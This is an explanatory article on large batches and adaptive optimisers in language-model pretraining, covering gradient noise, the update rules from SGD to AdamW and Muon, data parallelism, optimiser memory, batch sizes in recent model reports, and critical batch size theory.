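# Large Batches and Adaptive Optimisers in Language-Model Pretraining: Practice, Speed-ups and Convergence Theory

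## Batches, gradient noise and optimisers: the basic terms

Pretraining is the phase in which a language model learns to predict text. The model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. Training lowers the loss by making many thousands of small changes to the weights.

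Each of those changes depends on the batch size, which is how much text goes into it, and the optimiser, which is the rule that turns the information from that text into new weights. Developers of language models nearly always combine large batches with Adam (Kingma and Ba, *Adam*, 2014) or a close variant of it. According to *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025), until about 2018 stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum was considered more accurate on unseen data, and people reserved Adam for speed runs and quick comparisons. But language models built on the Transformer architecture needed Adam from the start. Even training recipes that use Muon, a newer optimiser, mostly keep a form of Adam for the text embeddings, the normalisation layers and the output layer.

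### What happens in one step

Each training step begins with a batch, a random sample of text sequences from the training set. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an online guide to training on many GPUs, divides the rest of the step into three parts. In the forward pass, the model computes its predictions for the batch, and the loss is calculated from them. The backward pass computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The optimiser then updates the weights, and the next step starts with new text. When many GPUs share the work, each processes part of the batch, and they average their gradients before the update.

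In symbols, the batch gradient at step $t$ is

$$g_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\nabla \ell(w_t; x_b),$$

where $w_t$ stands for all the weights, $x_b$ for one training example, $\ell$ for the loss on that example and $B$ for the batch size. An example here is a sequence of fixed length, but practitioners usually quote the batch in tokens: 1,024 sequences of 512 tokens make a batch of 524,288 tokens. Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, put the usual size in large-scale training at $10^5$ to $10^7$ tokens per update.

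### Why a larger batch is less noisy

Training aims to reduce the loss over all the data, but computing the gradient of that loss, $G$, would take a pass through the whole training set. The batch gradient $g_t$ is an estimate of $G$, and the difference between the two is the gradient noise.

If the gradient for a single weight has variance $\sigma^2$ across examples, and the examples are drawn independently, the sum of $B$ such gradients has variance $B\sigma^2$. Dividing a quantity by $B$ divides its variance by $B^2$, so the average has variance $B\sigma^2/B^2 = \sigma^2/B$. Its expected value is $G$ for any $B$. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, state the same rule for all weights at once, with a covariance matrix in place of $\sigma^2$.

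Suppose the true gradient for some weight is 0.1, and gradients from single examples vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. With one example per batch, the noise is ten times the signal, and the step goes in the wrong direction almost as often as in the right one. With 100 examples, the standard deviation of the batch gradient falls to 0.1, as large as the signal. With 10,000 examples it is 0.01, a tenth of the signal. Cutting the noise tenfold takes a batch 100 times larger. Once the noise is well below the signal, the batch gradient almost matches the true one, and extra examples barely improve the step. McCandlish and colleagues therefore expect the critical batch size, above which a larger batch needs noticeably more data to reach the same loss, to lie roughly where the noise equals the signal.

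The rule has conditions. McCandlish and colleagues note that for batches drawn without replacement from a dataset of $D$ examples, the variance scales like $1/B - 1/D$, which reaches zero when the batch is the whole dataset. Neighbouring tokens in a text are also far from independent, so the derivation strictly applies to sequences, not tokens. The rule also requires a usable value of $\sigma^2$. *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (2019), by Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues, reports that the estimated gradient variance for an image classifier settled as samples were added, but the estimate for BERT, an early Transformer language model, had not settled even near $10^7$ samples. The formula still holds, because a finite dataset always has a finite variance, but the BERT result suggests that rare, very large gradients dominate $\sigma^2$. An average over a moderate batch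 can then be less reliable than the formula suggests.

### The update rules, from SGD to AdamW

Plain SGD multiplies the gradient by a learning rate $\eta$ and subtracts the result from the weights. Momentum adds a running total of past gradients, $u_t$:

$$u_t = \gamma u_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, u_t.$$

The constant $\gamma$, often 0.9, sets how slowly old gradients fade. Each gradient also contributes to later steps, and Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) calculate in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* that its total contribution is $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ times the gradient, or $10\eta$ times the gradient at $\gamma = 0.9$. Glentis and colleagues instead multiply each new gradient by $1-\gamma$ before adding it, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ the same learning rate has a tenth of the effect. This difference matters when comparing SGD learning rates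 between papers.

SGD applies one learning rate to every weight. AdaGrad, from Duchi, Hazan and Singer's *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization* (2011), gives each weight $i$ its own:

$$s_{t,i} = s_{t-1,i} + g_{t,i}^2, \qquad w_{t+1,i} = w_{t,i} - \eta\,\frac{g_{t,i}}{\sqrt{s_{t,i}}}.$$

Here $s_{t,i}$ is the sum of all squared gradients that the weight has received so far. Implementations add a small constant to avoid division by zero. Duchi and colleagues had sparse data in mind, where an informative feature may appear only a few times. A weight that has received a gradient of 1 at each of 100 steps moves by $\eta/10$ at the last step, while a weight that gets its first gradient of 1 at step 100 moves by the full $\eta$. The drawback is that the sum never falls, so step sizes for active weights keep shrinking.

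Adam replaces the sum with a running average that forgets, and applies momentum as well:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2,$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

All operations apply to each weight separately. $m_t$ is a running average of the gradient, and $v_t$ is a running average of its square. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how many past steps the averages cover, roughly $1/(1-\beta)$. Kingma and Ba's defaults are $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, where $\epsilon$ guards against division by zero. Language-model work often sets $\beta_2$ to 0.95, which shortens the averaging window for squared gradients from about 1,000 steps to about 20. The hats mark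 a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero. After one step, $m_1$ is only $0.1\,g_1$, and dividing by $1 - 0.9$ restores it to $g_1$.

AdamW, from Loshchilov and Hutter's *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), adds weight decay, a steady pull of every weight towards zero:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda w_t.$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical $\lambda$ for language models. With $\eta = 0.001$, each weight loses 0.01% of its value per step. The older method, L2 regularisation, adds $\lambda w_t$ to the gradient. For plain SGD the two methods are equivalent after rescaling $\lambda$. They differ in Adam because the denominator also divides the $\lambda w_t$ term, so weights with a history of large gradients hardly decay at all. Loshchilov and Hutter's own algorithm leaves the base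 learning rate out of the decay term, so their values of $\lambda$ are not comparable with that 0.1.

### One step on two weights

Let weight $a$ have gradient 1 and weight $b$ gradient 0.001, and let this be the first step, with all running averages at zero.

| | Gradient | SGD step, $\eta = 0.1$ | AdaGrad step, $\eta = 0.001$ | Adam step, $\eta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $a$ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
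| Weight $b$ | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.00099999 |

SGD moves $a$ a thousand times as far as $b$. On Adam's first step, $\hat m_1 = g_1$ and $\hat v_1 = g_1^2$, so the size of the gradient cancels and both weights move by $\eta = 0.001$, apart from a tiny difference due to $\epsilon$. If the gradients stay the same, Adam keeps moving both weights by 0.001 per step, while AdaGrad's step shrinks to 0.0001 by step 100.

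Whether equal steps help depends on why $b$'s gradient is small. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12 a^2 + \tfrac12 (0.001)\, b^2$ and both weights start at 1. The gradients are then 1 and 0.001, although both weights are equally far from their best value, 0. Plain SGD diverges on $a$ if the learning rate exceeds 2. At a learning rate of 1, it brings $a$ to 0 in one step but takes about 690 steps to bring $b$ halfway there. Moving each weight by 0.01 per step would bring both to 0 in 100 steps. But if $b$'s gradient were small because $b$ was already near its best value, equal steps would overshoot.

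Glentis and colleagues measured the imbalance in a 130-million-parameter LLaMA trained with batches of half a million tokens. They compared the factor by which each optimiser multiplies the averaged gradient, which for Adam is $\eta/(\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon)$. Averaged within each layer, Adam's factor was between about $10^2$ and $10^4$ for most of training. SGD's was at most 0.5, and training diverged when they raised it further. Adam therefore moved the weights much more for the same averaged gradient, even though its nominal learning rate was 0.003 and SGD's was 0.5.

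### Adam without its averages

Set $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\epsilon$ to zero, and Adam's update collapses to

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{g_t}{\sqrt{g_t^2}} = w_t - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}(g_t).$$

This is sign descent, in which every weight moves up or down by $\eta$ regardless of the gradient's size. Adam builds on an earlier optimiser, RMSprop, whose inventors described it as a mini-batch version of using the gradient's sign, as Bernstein and Newhouse point out in *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024).

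Comparing sign descent with SGD requires three vector norms. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The $\ell_2$ norm, or ordinary length, is the square root of the sum of their squares. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute value. These norms can differ greatly for large models. In a model with a billion weights, a sign-descent step with $\eta = 0.001$ has $\ell_\infty$ norm 0.001, $\ell_2$ norm about 32 and $\ell_1$ norm one million.

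Bernstein and Newhouse show that SGD without momentum and sign descent solve the same problem under different norms. Both choose the step $\Delta$ that minimises $g^\top\Delta + \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$, the predicted change in loss plus a penalty on step size, weighted by a constant $\kappa$. With the $\ell_2$ norm the answer is $-g/\kappa$, which is ordinary gradient descent. The $\ell_\infty$ norm penalises only the largest change to any weight. If that change is $r$, the best step moves every weight by $r$ against the sign of its gradient, which lowers the predicted loss by $r\|g\|_1$. Minimising $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}r^2 - r\|g\|_1$ gives $r = \|g\|_1/\kappa$, so the step is $-(\|g\|_1/\kappa)\operatorname{sign}(g)$. In practice, sign descent drops the factor $\|g\|_1$ and uses a step size set in advance. This derivation does not explain why the $\ell_\infty$ norm should suit a neural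 network.

### Progress per step, per token and per hour

A claim that one optimiser or batch size is "faster" can mean that it makes more progress per step, per token or per hour. Suppose two runs reach the same loss, and each step takes one second in both. Run A uses batches of 0.5 million tokens on 64 GPUs and needs 20,000 steps. Run B uses batches of 1 million tokens on 128 GPUs and needs 12,000 steps. B takes fewer steps and finishes sooner (3.3 hours against 5.6), but it processes more tokens (12 billion against 10 billion) and uses more GPU time (427 GPU-hours against 356).

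Shallue and colleagues express training time as the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. If communication between processors is fast and spare hardware is available, a larger batch leaves the time per step nearly unchanged, so reducing the number of steps shortens training. On a single fully used GPU, doubling the batch roughly doubles the time per step, which cancels the saving. Step counts therefore indicate speed only when the hardware is also specified. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) uses wall-clock time on standardised machines, partly because a count of steps or examples doesn't reflect the advantage of an algorithm that saves memory and so leaves room for a larger batch.

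The effects of batch size and number of steps are especially easy to confuse when comparing Adam with SGD. In one experiment, Srećković and colleagues trained every run on 1.3 billion tokens. With 512-token sequences, that allows about 39,700 steps at 64 sequences per batch, but only about 2,480 at 1,024. If SGD does badly with the larger batch, the cause may be the batch size itself or the smaller number of steps. The researchers therefore also compared the optimisers at equal numbers of steps.

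### If noise were the reason for Adam

One explanation for Adam's success is that it copes well with noise. Zhang and colleagues argued for a version of this in 2019. They reported that the gradient noise in BERT was heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values were far more common than under a bell curve. A single extreme gradient can disrupt SGD, whereas an adaptive method limits its effect.

Adam's formula does contain a response to noise. Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, rewrote the update for each weight as the sign of $m_t$ times $\eta$ times the factor

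$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_B^2/G^2}},$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of the batch gradient and $G$ the true gradient, provided that Adam's running averages track both reasonably well. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) derives the same form for the case $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. The noisier the gradient, the shorter the step. For the weight with true gradient 0.1 and single-example standard deviation 1, the factor is about 0.10 at a batch of one example, 0.71 at 100 and 0.995 at 10,000. At large batch, then, the response to noise has almost nothing left to do, and what remains is close to sign descent with momentum.

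In *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (2023), Kunstner, Chen and colleagues found that Adam's lead over SGD grew on their language tasks when they enlarged the batch until it covered the whole training set. If Adam's main merit were coping with noise, its lead should have shrunk, because a large batch removes noise from SGD's gradients as well. Plain SGD should then be good enough at the batch sizes that language-model developers use.

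## Why pretraining on many GPUs uses very large batches with Adam

Most developers of open language models have chosen the pretraining batch size to suit the hardware available, according to a review in *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models* (Lau, Li and colleagues, 2025). *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes developers using larger batches so that GPUs can process more text in parallel and training takes fewer steps. Adam suits this way of training because the extra memory it needs matters less as the cluster grows.

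### One data-parallel step

In data parallelism, all workers use the same weights but process different text. A worker is one GPU, or a group of GPUs that share one copy of the model. The plainest version of a step goes like this:

1. Each of $N$ workers takes $b$ sequences of its own, which makes a batch of $Nb$ sequences.
2. Each worker runs the forward and backward pass on its sequences and obtains a gradient averaged over them.
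3. The workers average their gradients over the network, in an operation known as an all-reduce. All of them then hold the same averaged gradient.
4. Each worker applies the optimiser. The weights, the gradient and the optimiser's running averages are identical everywhere, so the new weights are identical too.

Because each worker processes an equal share of the batch, averaging the workers' gradients gives the same result, apart from rounding, as computing the gradient of the whole batch on one GPU.

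*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, gives the batch size of its largest model as 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 33,554,432 tokens per step. On a cluster of 4,096 workers, each worker would process one sequence per step. If every worker must have at least one full sequence, a smaller batch would leave some of them idle.

A model with hundreds of billions of weights does not fit on one GPU, so large runs replace plain data parallelism with a sharded version. In the scheme that K2-Horizon's developers used, known as ZeRO-3 or fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU permanently stores only a small share of the weights. The GPUs gather each layer's weights from one another just before computing that layer, discard the gathered copy afterwards, and gather the weights again for the backward pass. Each GPU then receives the averaged gradient for its own share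 only and updates that share. Gathering the weights adds traffic between GPUs, but most of it can take place while they compute.

### Why small batches leave GPUs waiting

The workers must exchange gradients once per step, and the size of that exchange depends on the number of weights, not on the amount of text. For a model with 8 billion weights, the gradient in 32-bit numbers occupies 32 GB, and each server sends about twice that in a standard all-reduce. Each K2-Horizon server has eight GPUs and a combined network speed of 400 GB per second, so the exchange would take at least 0.16 seconds.

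Computing time does depend on the amount of text, because training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. A GPU that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second needs about one second for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, and most of the exchange can happen during the backward pass. With only 1,024 tokens per GPU, the computation takes 0.12 seconds, which is shorter than the exchange, so the GPUs have to wait for it. Very small workloads also use a GPU's arithmetic units inefficiently, even without network traffic.

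The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a Japanese family of open models, gives an example of this limit. The developers trained 8-billion-parameter test models on 400 billion tokens each, with batches of 1,024, 512 and 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens. Each reduction in batch size improved scores on downstream tasks. But the smallest batch, about 1 million tokens, did not scale efficiently to the number of GPUs they planned to use, so they settled on 512 sequences.

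Steps also have to run in order, because each one starts from the weights the last one produced. K2-Horizon's largest model processed 15.1 trillion tokens in 450,000 steps. With batches of half a million tokens, it would have needed 28.8 million steps, which would take 167 days at half a second per step. With the large batch, each step could take 32 seconds and the run would still finish in the same time. The next section covers how much of this saving remains when model quality is also considered.

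### Gradient accumulation

A worker's share of the batch can be too large for its memory, mainly because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. The worker then divides its share into micro-batches. It runs the forward and backward pass on the first, stores the gradient, does the same with the second, adds the two gradients, and so on. The workers average their sums and update the weights only after the last micro-batch. The batch size is therefore

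$$\text{workers} \times \text{sequences per micro-batch} \times \text{micro-batches per step}.$$

If each of 512 workers processes eight micro-batches of one sequence, the batch is again 4,096 sequences. The step takes about eight times as long as it would with one micro-batch, but the workers still exchange gradients only once, so communication takes a smaller share of the time.

Gradient accumulation lets a small cluster use the same batch size as a large one, but it adds no parallelism. Some researchers consider it wasteful when the batch could be smaller.

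### Splitting the model as well as the batch

Developers can also have several GPUs work on the same sequence, which lets them use more GPUs without enlarging the batch. In tensor parallelism, each GPU in a group holds a slice of every weight matrix and computes that slice's part of every layer. If eight GPUs share each copy of the model, 4,096 GPUs form 512 workers. With one sequence per worker, the batch is then 4.2 million tokens instead of 33.6 million.

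Larger groups would shrink the batch further, but tensor parallelism requires communication inside every layer, and only the links within a server are fast enough for that traffic. *K2-Horizon* therefore limits the groups to eight GPUs. The largest model is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, or experts. It also uses expert parallelism, dividing the experts among the GPUs of each group.

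Long sequences tighten the limit on workers. When K2-Horizon's developers later raised the sequence length to 524,288 tokens, they kept the batch at 33.6 million tokens, so each batch held only 64 sequences. They split each sequence across four such groups (32 GPUs in total) using context parallelism. The 64 sequences could therefore occupy at most 2,048 GPUs at a time.

Pipeline parallelism, by contrast, favours larger batches. It gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, a different block of layers, and micro-batches pass through the blocks in turn. GPUs with later blocks sit idle until the first micro-batch reaches them, and those with early blocks sit idle at the end. In the simplest schedule, with $p$ blocks and $m$ micro-batches, the idle share of the time is $(p-1)/(m+p-1)$. For 16 blocks, that is 48% with 16 micro-batches and 19% with 64, so a pipeline needs a fairly large batch to run efficiently.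 K2-Horizon's developers avoided pipelines for this reason. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a trillion-parameter model with a 16-way pipeline and a more elaborate schedule that shortens the idle periods.

### What Adam costs in memory

Adam stores two extra numbers per weight, the running averages $m$ and $v$, while SGD with momentum stores one. In 32-bit precision, Adam's two averages take 8 bytes per weight. K2-Horizon's largest model has 379 billion total weights, so its averages would need about 3 terabytes. The GPUs in that cluster have 141 GB of memory each, so it would take 22 of them to hold the averages alone, without any weights or gradients.

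In plain data parallelism, every worker stores a full copy of both averages. ZeRO, the family of methods that includes ZeRO-3, removes this duplication by storing on each GPU only the averages for its share of the weights. Spread over 1,024 GPUs, the 3 terabytes become 3 GB per GPU, about 2% of its memory. Kimi K2's developers used ZeRO-1, which shards only the optimiser's state. They report that this state takes up negligible memory per GPU on a large cluster, and that on a small cluster of 32 servers they can move part of it to the servers' ordinary memory.

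Adding data-parallel GPUs increases the batch size and reduces Adam's memory use per GPU. Large batches also make Adam's share of the computing time trivial, because an update takes perhaps a dozen operations per weight, far fewer than a forward and backward pass over millions of tokens.

Adam is also unusually easy to shard because it updates each weight separately, so any GPU can update any part of a matrix without needing the rest. Muon, though, needs the gradient of a whole weight matrix at once. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers therefore assigned complete matrices to GPUs in a way that balanced the load, padded the shares to equal size, which usually took less than 10% extra memory, and let some groups of GPUs repeat the same update.

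Muon needs less memory than Adam because it stores only one number per weight. Sharding makes this advantage less important but doesn't remove it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) cites Adam's memory use as a problem for Engram, a newly added component. It switches to a relative of Muon that keeps only a momentum buffer, and reports that this optimiser also outperformed Adam.

### Batch sizes and optimisers in real runs

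The table lists batch sizes in tokens, with Adam's $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ in brackets. GPT-3, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are older reference points. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes Arcee Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Batch size in tokens | Optimiser | Source for batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 32,000, rising linearly to 3.2 million over the first 4–12 billion tokens | Adam | Lau and colleagues |
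| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 4 million, then 8 million, then 16 million for most of the run | AdamW | Lau and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Rising to 63 million | AdamW | *K2-Horizon* |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 67 million throughout | MuonClip, a variant of Muon | *Kimi K2 Technical Report* |
| Arcee Trinity Large (2026) | 101 million, then 134 million after 4.9 trillion tokens | Muon; AdamW for embeddings and output layer | Sirovatka and colleagues |
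| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | Rising to 75.5 million | Muon; AdamW (0.9, 0.95) for embeddings, output layer and normalisation | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Rising to 94.4 million | As for Flash | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| LLM-jp-4 8B (2026) | 2.1 million, then 8.4 million after 6.3 trillion tokens | AdamW (0.9, 0.95) | *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B (2026) | 4.2 million, then 8.4 million after 6.3 trillion tokens | AdamW (0.9, 0.95) | *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* |
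| K2-Horizon 0.9B (2026) | 8.4 million throughout | AdamW (0.9, 0.95) | *K2-Horizon* |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B to 36B (2026) | 19.9 million throughout | AdamW (0.9, 0.95) | *K2-Horizon* |
| K2-Horizon 375B (2026) | 33.6 million throughout | AdamW (0.9, 0.95) | *K2-Horizon* |

The largest batch here is about 40 times the size of GPT-3's, but the number of updates differs widely between recent runs. Kimi K2 took about 231,000 updates to train on 15.5 trillion tokens, whereas the 8-billion-parameter LLM-jp-4 took 3.5 million updates to train on 10.5 trillion.

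The LLM-jp-4 and K2-Horizon runs, both reported in autumn 2026, use only AdamW. Kimi K2, Trinity and DeepSeek-V4 use Muon for the weight matrices. Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2, seems to use Muon too, since *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* names it and GLM 5 as models that confirmed the benefit of applying Muon to each attention head separately. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Kimi K3* (2026). In this small sample, the models with a trillion parameters or more use Muon, and the largest model trained with AdamW alone has 375 billion.

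LLM-jp-4, K2-Horizon and DeepSeek-V4 all use Adam with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, even though their batches range from 2.1 to 94.4 million tokens. With this $\beta_2$, Adam averages squared gradients over about 20 steps, which is about 42 million tokens in the first phase of the smaller LLM-jp-4 model and 670 million in the largest K2-Horizon model. In tests for LLM-jp-4 at the chosen batch of 512 sequences, $\beta_2 = 0.99$ gave no consistent improvement. The constant $\epsilon$ varies much more, from $10^{-8}$ in LLM-jp-4 to $10^{-20}$ in DeepSeek-V4.

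### The reasons developers give

Trinity's developers are the most explicit about hardware. They trained the large model on 2,048 GPUs, with six sequences per GPU at first and eight later, and increased the batch to improve throughput. When they moved the smallest Trinity model from 256 to 512 GPUs during training, they doubled its batch from 4,096 to 8,192 sequences, so that each GPU kept its 16 sequences. They made the same doubling when the middle model went from 64 GPUs to 512. They said that both changes were meant to use the hardware better.

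The developers of K2-Horizon first aimed for a batch of 67 million tokens, close to DeepSeek-V3's, because the two models had similar token budgets. They then tested this choice on small models of three widths. For each width, they scaled the target batch down in proportion to the square root of the token budget, which gave 1.4 to 2.1 million tokens, and compared it with a batch about half that size, trying nine learning rates for each. The smaller batch lowered the final training loss by 2.7%, 5.1% and 3.4%. Validation loss fell by only 1.1% and 0.4% for two of the widths and rose by 0.1% for the third. On this basis, they halved the target for the big model. The validation results support that decision only weakly, and they come from far smaller models. Still, the experiment suggests that the first target was larger than necessary, and that testing a batch size is better than copying another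 team's.

Other batch sizes are given without a full explanation. The training recipe in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* gives 67 million tokens and the description of the training set-up in *DeepSeek-V4* gives maximum batch sizes, both without a reason. The LLM-jp-4 developers explain why they used 512 sequences but not why they later increased the batch to 2,048. Lau and colleagues cite an earlier small model, Stable LM 2 1.6B, as an exception because its developers explained that they had weighed shorter training time against the extra tokens needed to reach the same loss.

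Developers give clearer reasons for their optimiser when they choose something other than Adam. Sirovatka and colleagues say they chose Muon because models learn more from each token with it than with AdamW, and because it has a larger critical batch size. Kimi K2's developers also cite Muon's token efficiency. The optimiser sections of the K2-Horizon and LLM-jp-4 reports list AdamW without arguing for it. None of these explanations mentions SGD.

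Convention probably explains much of that silence. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) calls adaptive methods such as Adam the de facto standard for large language models. Its experiments also support the convention at these batch sizes. With the number of training examples held fixed, the advantage moved from SGD towards Adam as the batch grew.

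## How far a larger batch saves time: the critical batch size

The saving in steps calculated above for K2-Horizon's largest model is for a fixed number of tokens. Beyond a certain size, however, a larger batch leaves the model with a higher loss after the same number of tokens, so the run needs more tokens to reach the same loss. The critical batch size is roughly the size at which this increase in tokens becomes serious.

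### The gain from a single step

McCandlish and colleagues estimated the critical batch size by asking how much one SGD step can lower the loss. Near the current weights $w$, they approximate the loss by a quadratic function. A step that subtracts $\eta g$, where $g$ is the batch gradient, then gives

$$L(w-\eta g) \approx L(w) - \eta\, G^\top g + \tfrac12 \eta^2\, g^\top H g.$$

Here $G$ is the true gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The $\eta$ term is the progress from moving downhill, and the $\eta^2$ term is the penalty for curvature, which makes long steps overshoot.

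The batch gradient is random, with mean $G$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma/B$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of gradients from single examples. On average, $G^\top g$ equals $|G|^2$, and $g^\top H g$ equals $G^\top H G + \operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)/B$. (The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.) The noise adds the second part because random movement in a curved valley raises the loss on average. The expected decrease in loss is therefore

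$$\eta |G|^2 - \tfrac12 \eta^2\left(G^\top H G + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right).$$

This is a parabola in $\eta$. Its highest point gives the best learning rate and the best improvement:

$$\eta_{\text{best}} = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{1+B_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad \Delta L_{\text{best}} = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1+B_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^\top H G}.$$

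The constants $\eta_{\max} = |G|^2/(G^\top H G)$ and $\Delta L_{\max} = |G|^4/(2\,G^\top H G)$ are the values for a step without noise. Doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step when $B$ is far below $B_{\text{noise}}$, but hardly changes it when $B$ is far above.

The Hessian of a large model is expensive to work with. If the loss curves equally in all directions, $H$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and cancels out, which leaves

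$$B_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}.$$

This is the gradient noise scale, the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. For the weight in the earlier example, with true gradient 0.1 and standard deviation 1, it is $1/0.01 = 100$ examples. A batch of 10 makes 9% of the greatest possible progress per step, a batch of 100 makes 50%, and a batch of 1,000 makes 91%.

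### The trade-off over a whole run

A stretch of training that would take one step without noise takes $1+B_{\text{noise}}/B$ steps at batch size $B$. Adding up all the stretches gives the number of steps $S$ for the whole run, and multiplying by $B$ gives the number of tokens $E$:

$$S = S_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right), \qquad E = E_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right), \qquad B_{\text{crit}} = \frac{E_{\min}}{S_{\min}}.$$

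$S_{\min}$ is the number of steps an unlimited batch would need to reach the target loss, and $E_{\min}$ is the number of tokens a very small batch would need. If the noise scale changes during training, $B_{\text{crit}}$ is its average over the run.

Suppose that $S_{\min}$ is 10,000 steps and $E_{\min}$ is 10 billion tokens, so that the critical batch size is 1 million tokens.

| Batch size | Share of $B_{\text{crit}}$ | Steps | Tokens |
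|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 0.1 | 110,000 ($11\,S_{\min}$) | 11 billion ($1.1\,E_{\min}$) |
| 200,000 tokens | 0.2 | 60,000 ($6\,S_{\min}$) | 12 billion ($1.2\,E_{\min}$) |
| 1 million tokens | 1 | 20,000 ($2\,S_{\min}$) | 20 billion ($2\,E_{\min}$) |
| 10 million tokens | 10 | 11,000 ($1.1\,S_{\min}$) | 110 billion ($11\,E_{\min}$) |

If extra GPUs keep the time per step constant, training time is proportional to the number of steps, and computing cost is proportional to the number of tokens. Increasing the batch from 0.1 million to 1 million tokens then makes the run 5.5 times as fast for 1.8 times the cost, while increasing it from 1 million to 10 million makes the run only 1.8 times as fast for 5.5 times the cost.

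At $B_{\text{crit}}$ the run uses twice the minimum number of tokens, which is a lot for a developer with a large computing bill. Limiting the excess to 20% requires a batch five times smaller. Researchers have called both thresholds the "critical batch size", so their figures can differ by a factor of five even when they agree on the facts.

### Where the derivation fails

The derivation assumes SGD, and the simple form of the noise scale also assumes that $H$ is a multiple of the identity. Neither assumption holds for a language model trained with Adam, because Adam rescales the gradient weight by weight, so its step is not a noisy estimate of $G$, and the loss of a large network curves far more sharply in some directions than in others. McCandlish and colleagues add that the best next step may not be best for the whole run, and that in badly conditioned problems the weights tend to oscillate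 along the sharply curved directions.

They therefore tested the formulas by experiment. For each task they trained at many batch sizes, tuned the learning rate separately for each, and recorded the steps and examples needed to reach a series of performance targets. The trade-off curve fitted most of the results well, including some obtained with Adam. The noise scale was a rougher estimate, typically within an order of magnitude of the measured critical batch size. It was still useful because critical batch sizes ranged from about 40 images for a small image autoencoder to about 3 million frames for an agent playing one-on-one Dota 2.

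McCandlish and colleagues used Adam to train a language model that was an LSTM, a recurrent network common before the Transformer. Its critical batch size was about 700 tokens for the losses it reached early on and about 100,000 by the end of the run. The noise scale was about 1,000 tokens early in training and averaged 150,000 over the run. They had expected such growth, because the true gradient shrinks as the loss falls while the noise stays about the same. At equal loss, LSTMs of different sizes had similar noise scales.

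The noise scale is popular partly because it takes little computation to measure. The squared length of a batch gradient is on average $|G|^2 + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/B$, so measuring it at two batch sizes gives two equations for the two unknowns. In data-parallel training, each worker's gradient before the all-reduce serves as the small-batch gradient, and the averaged gradient serves as the large-batch one.

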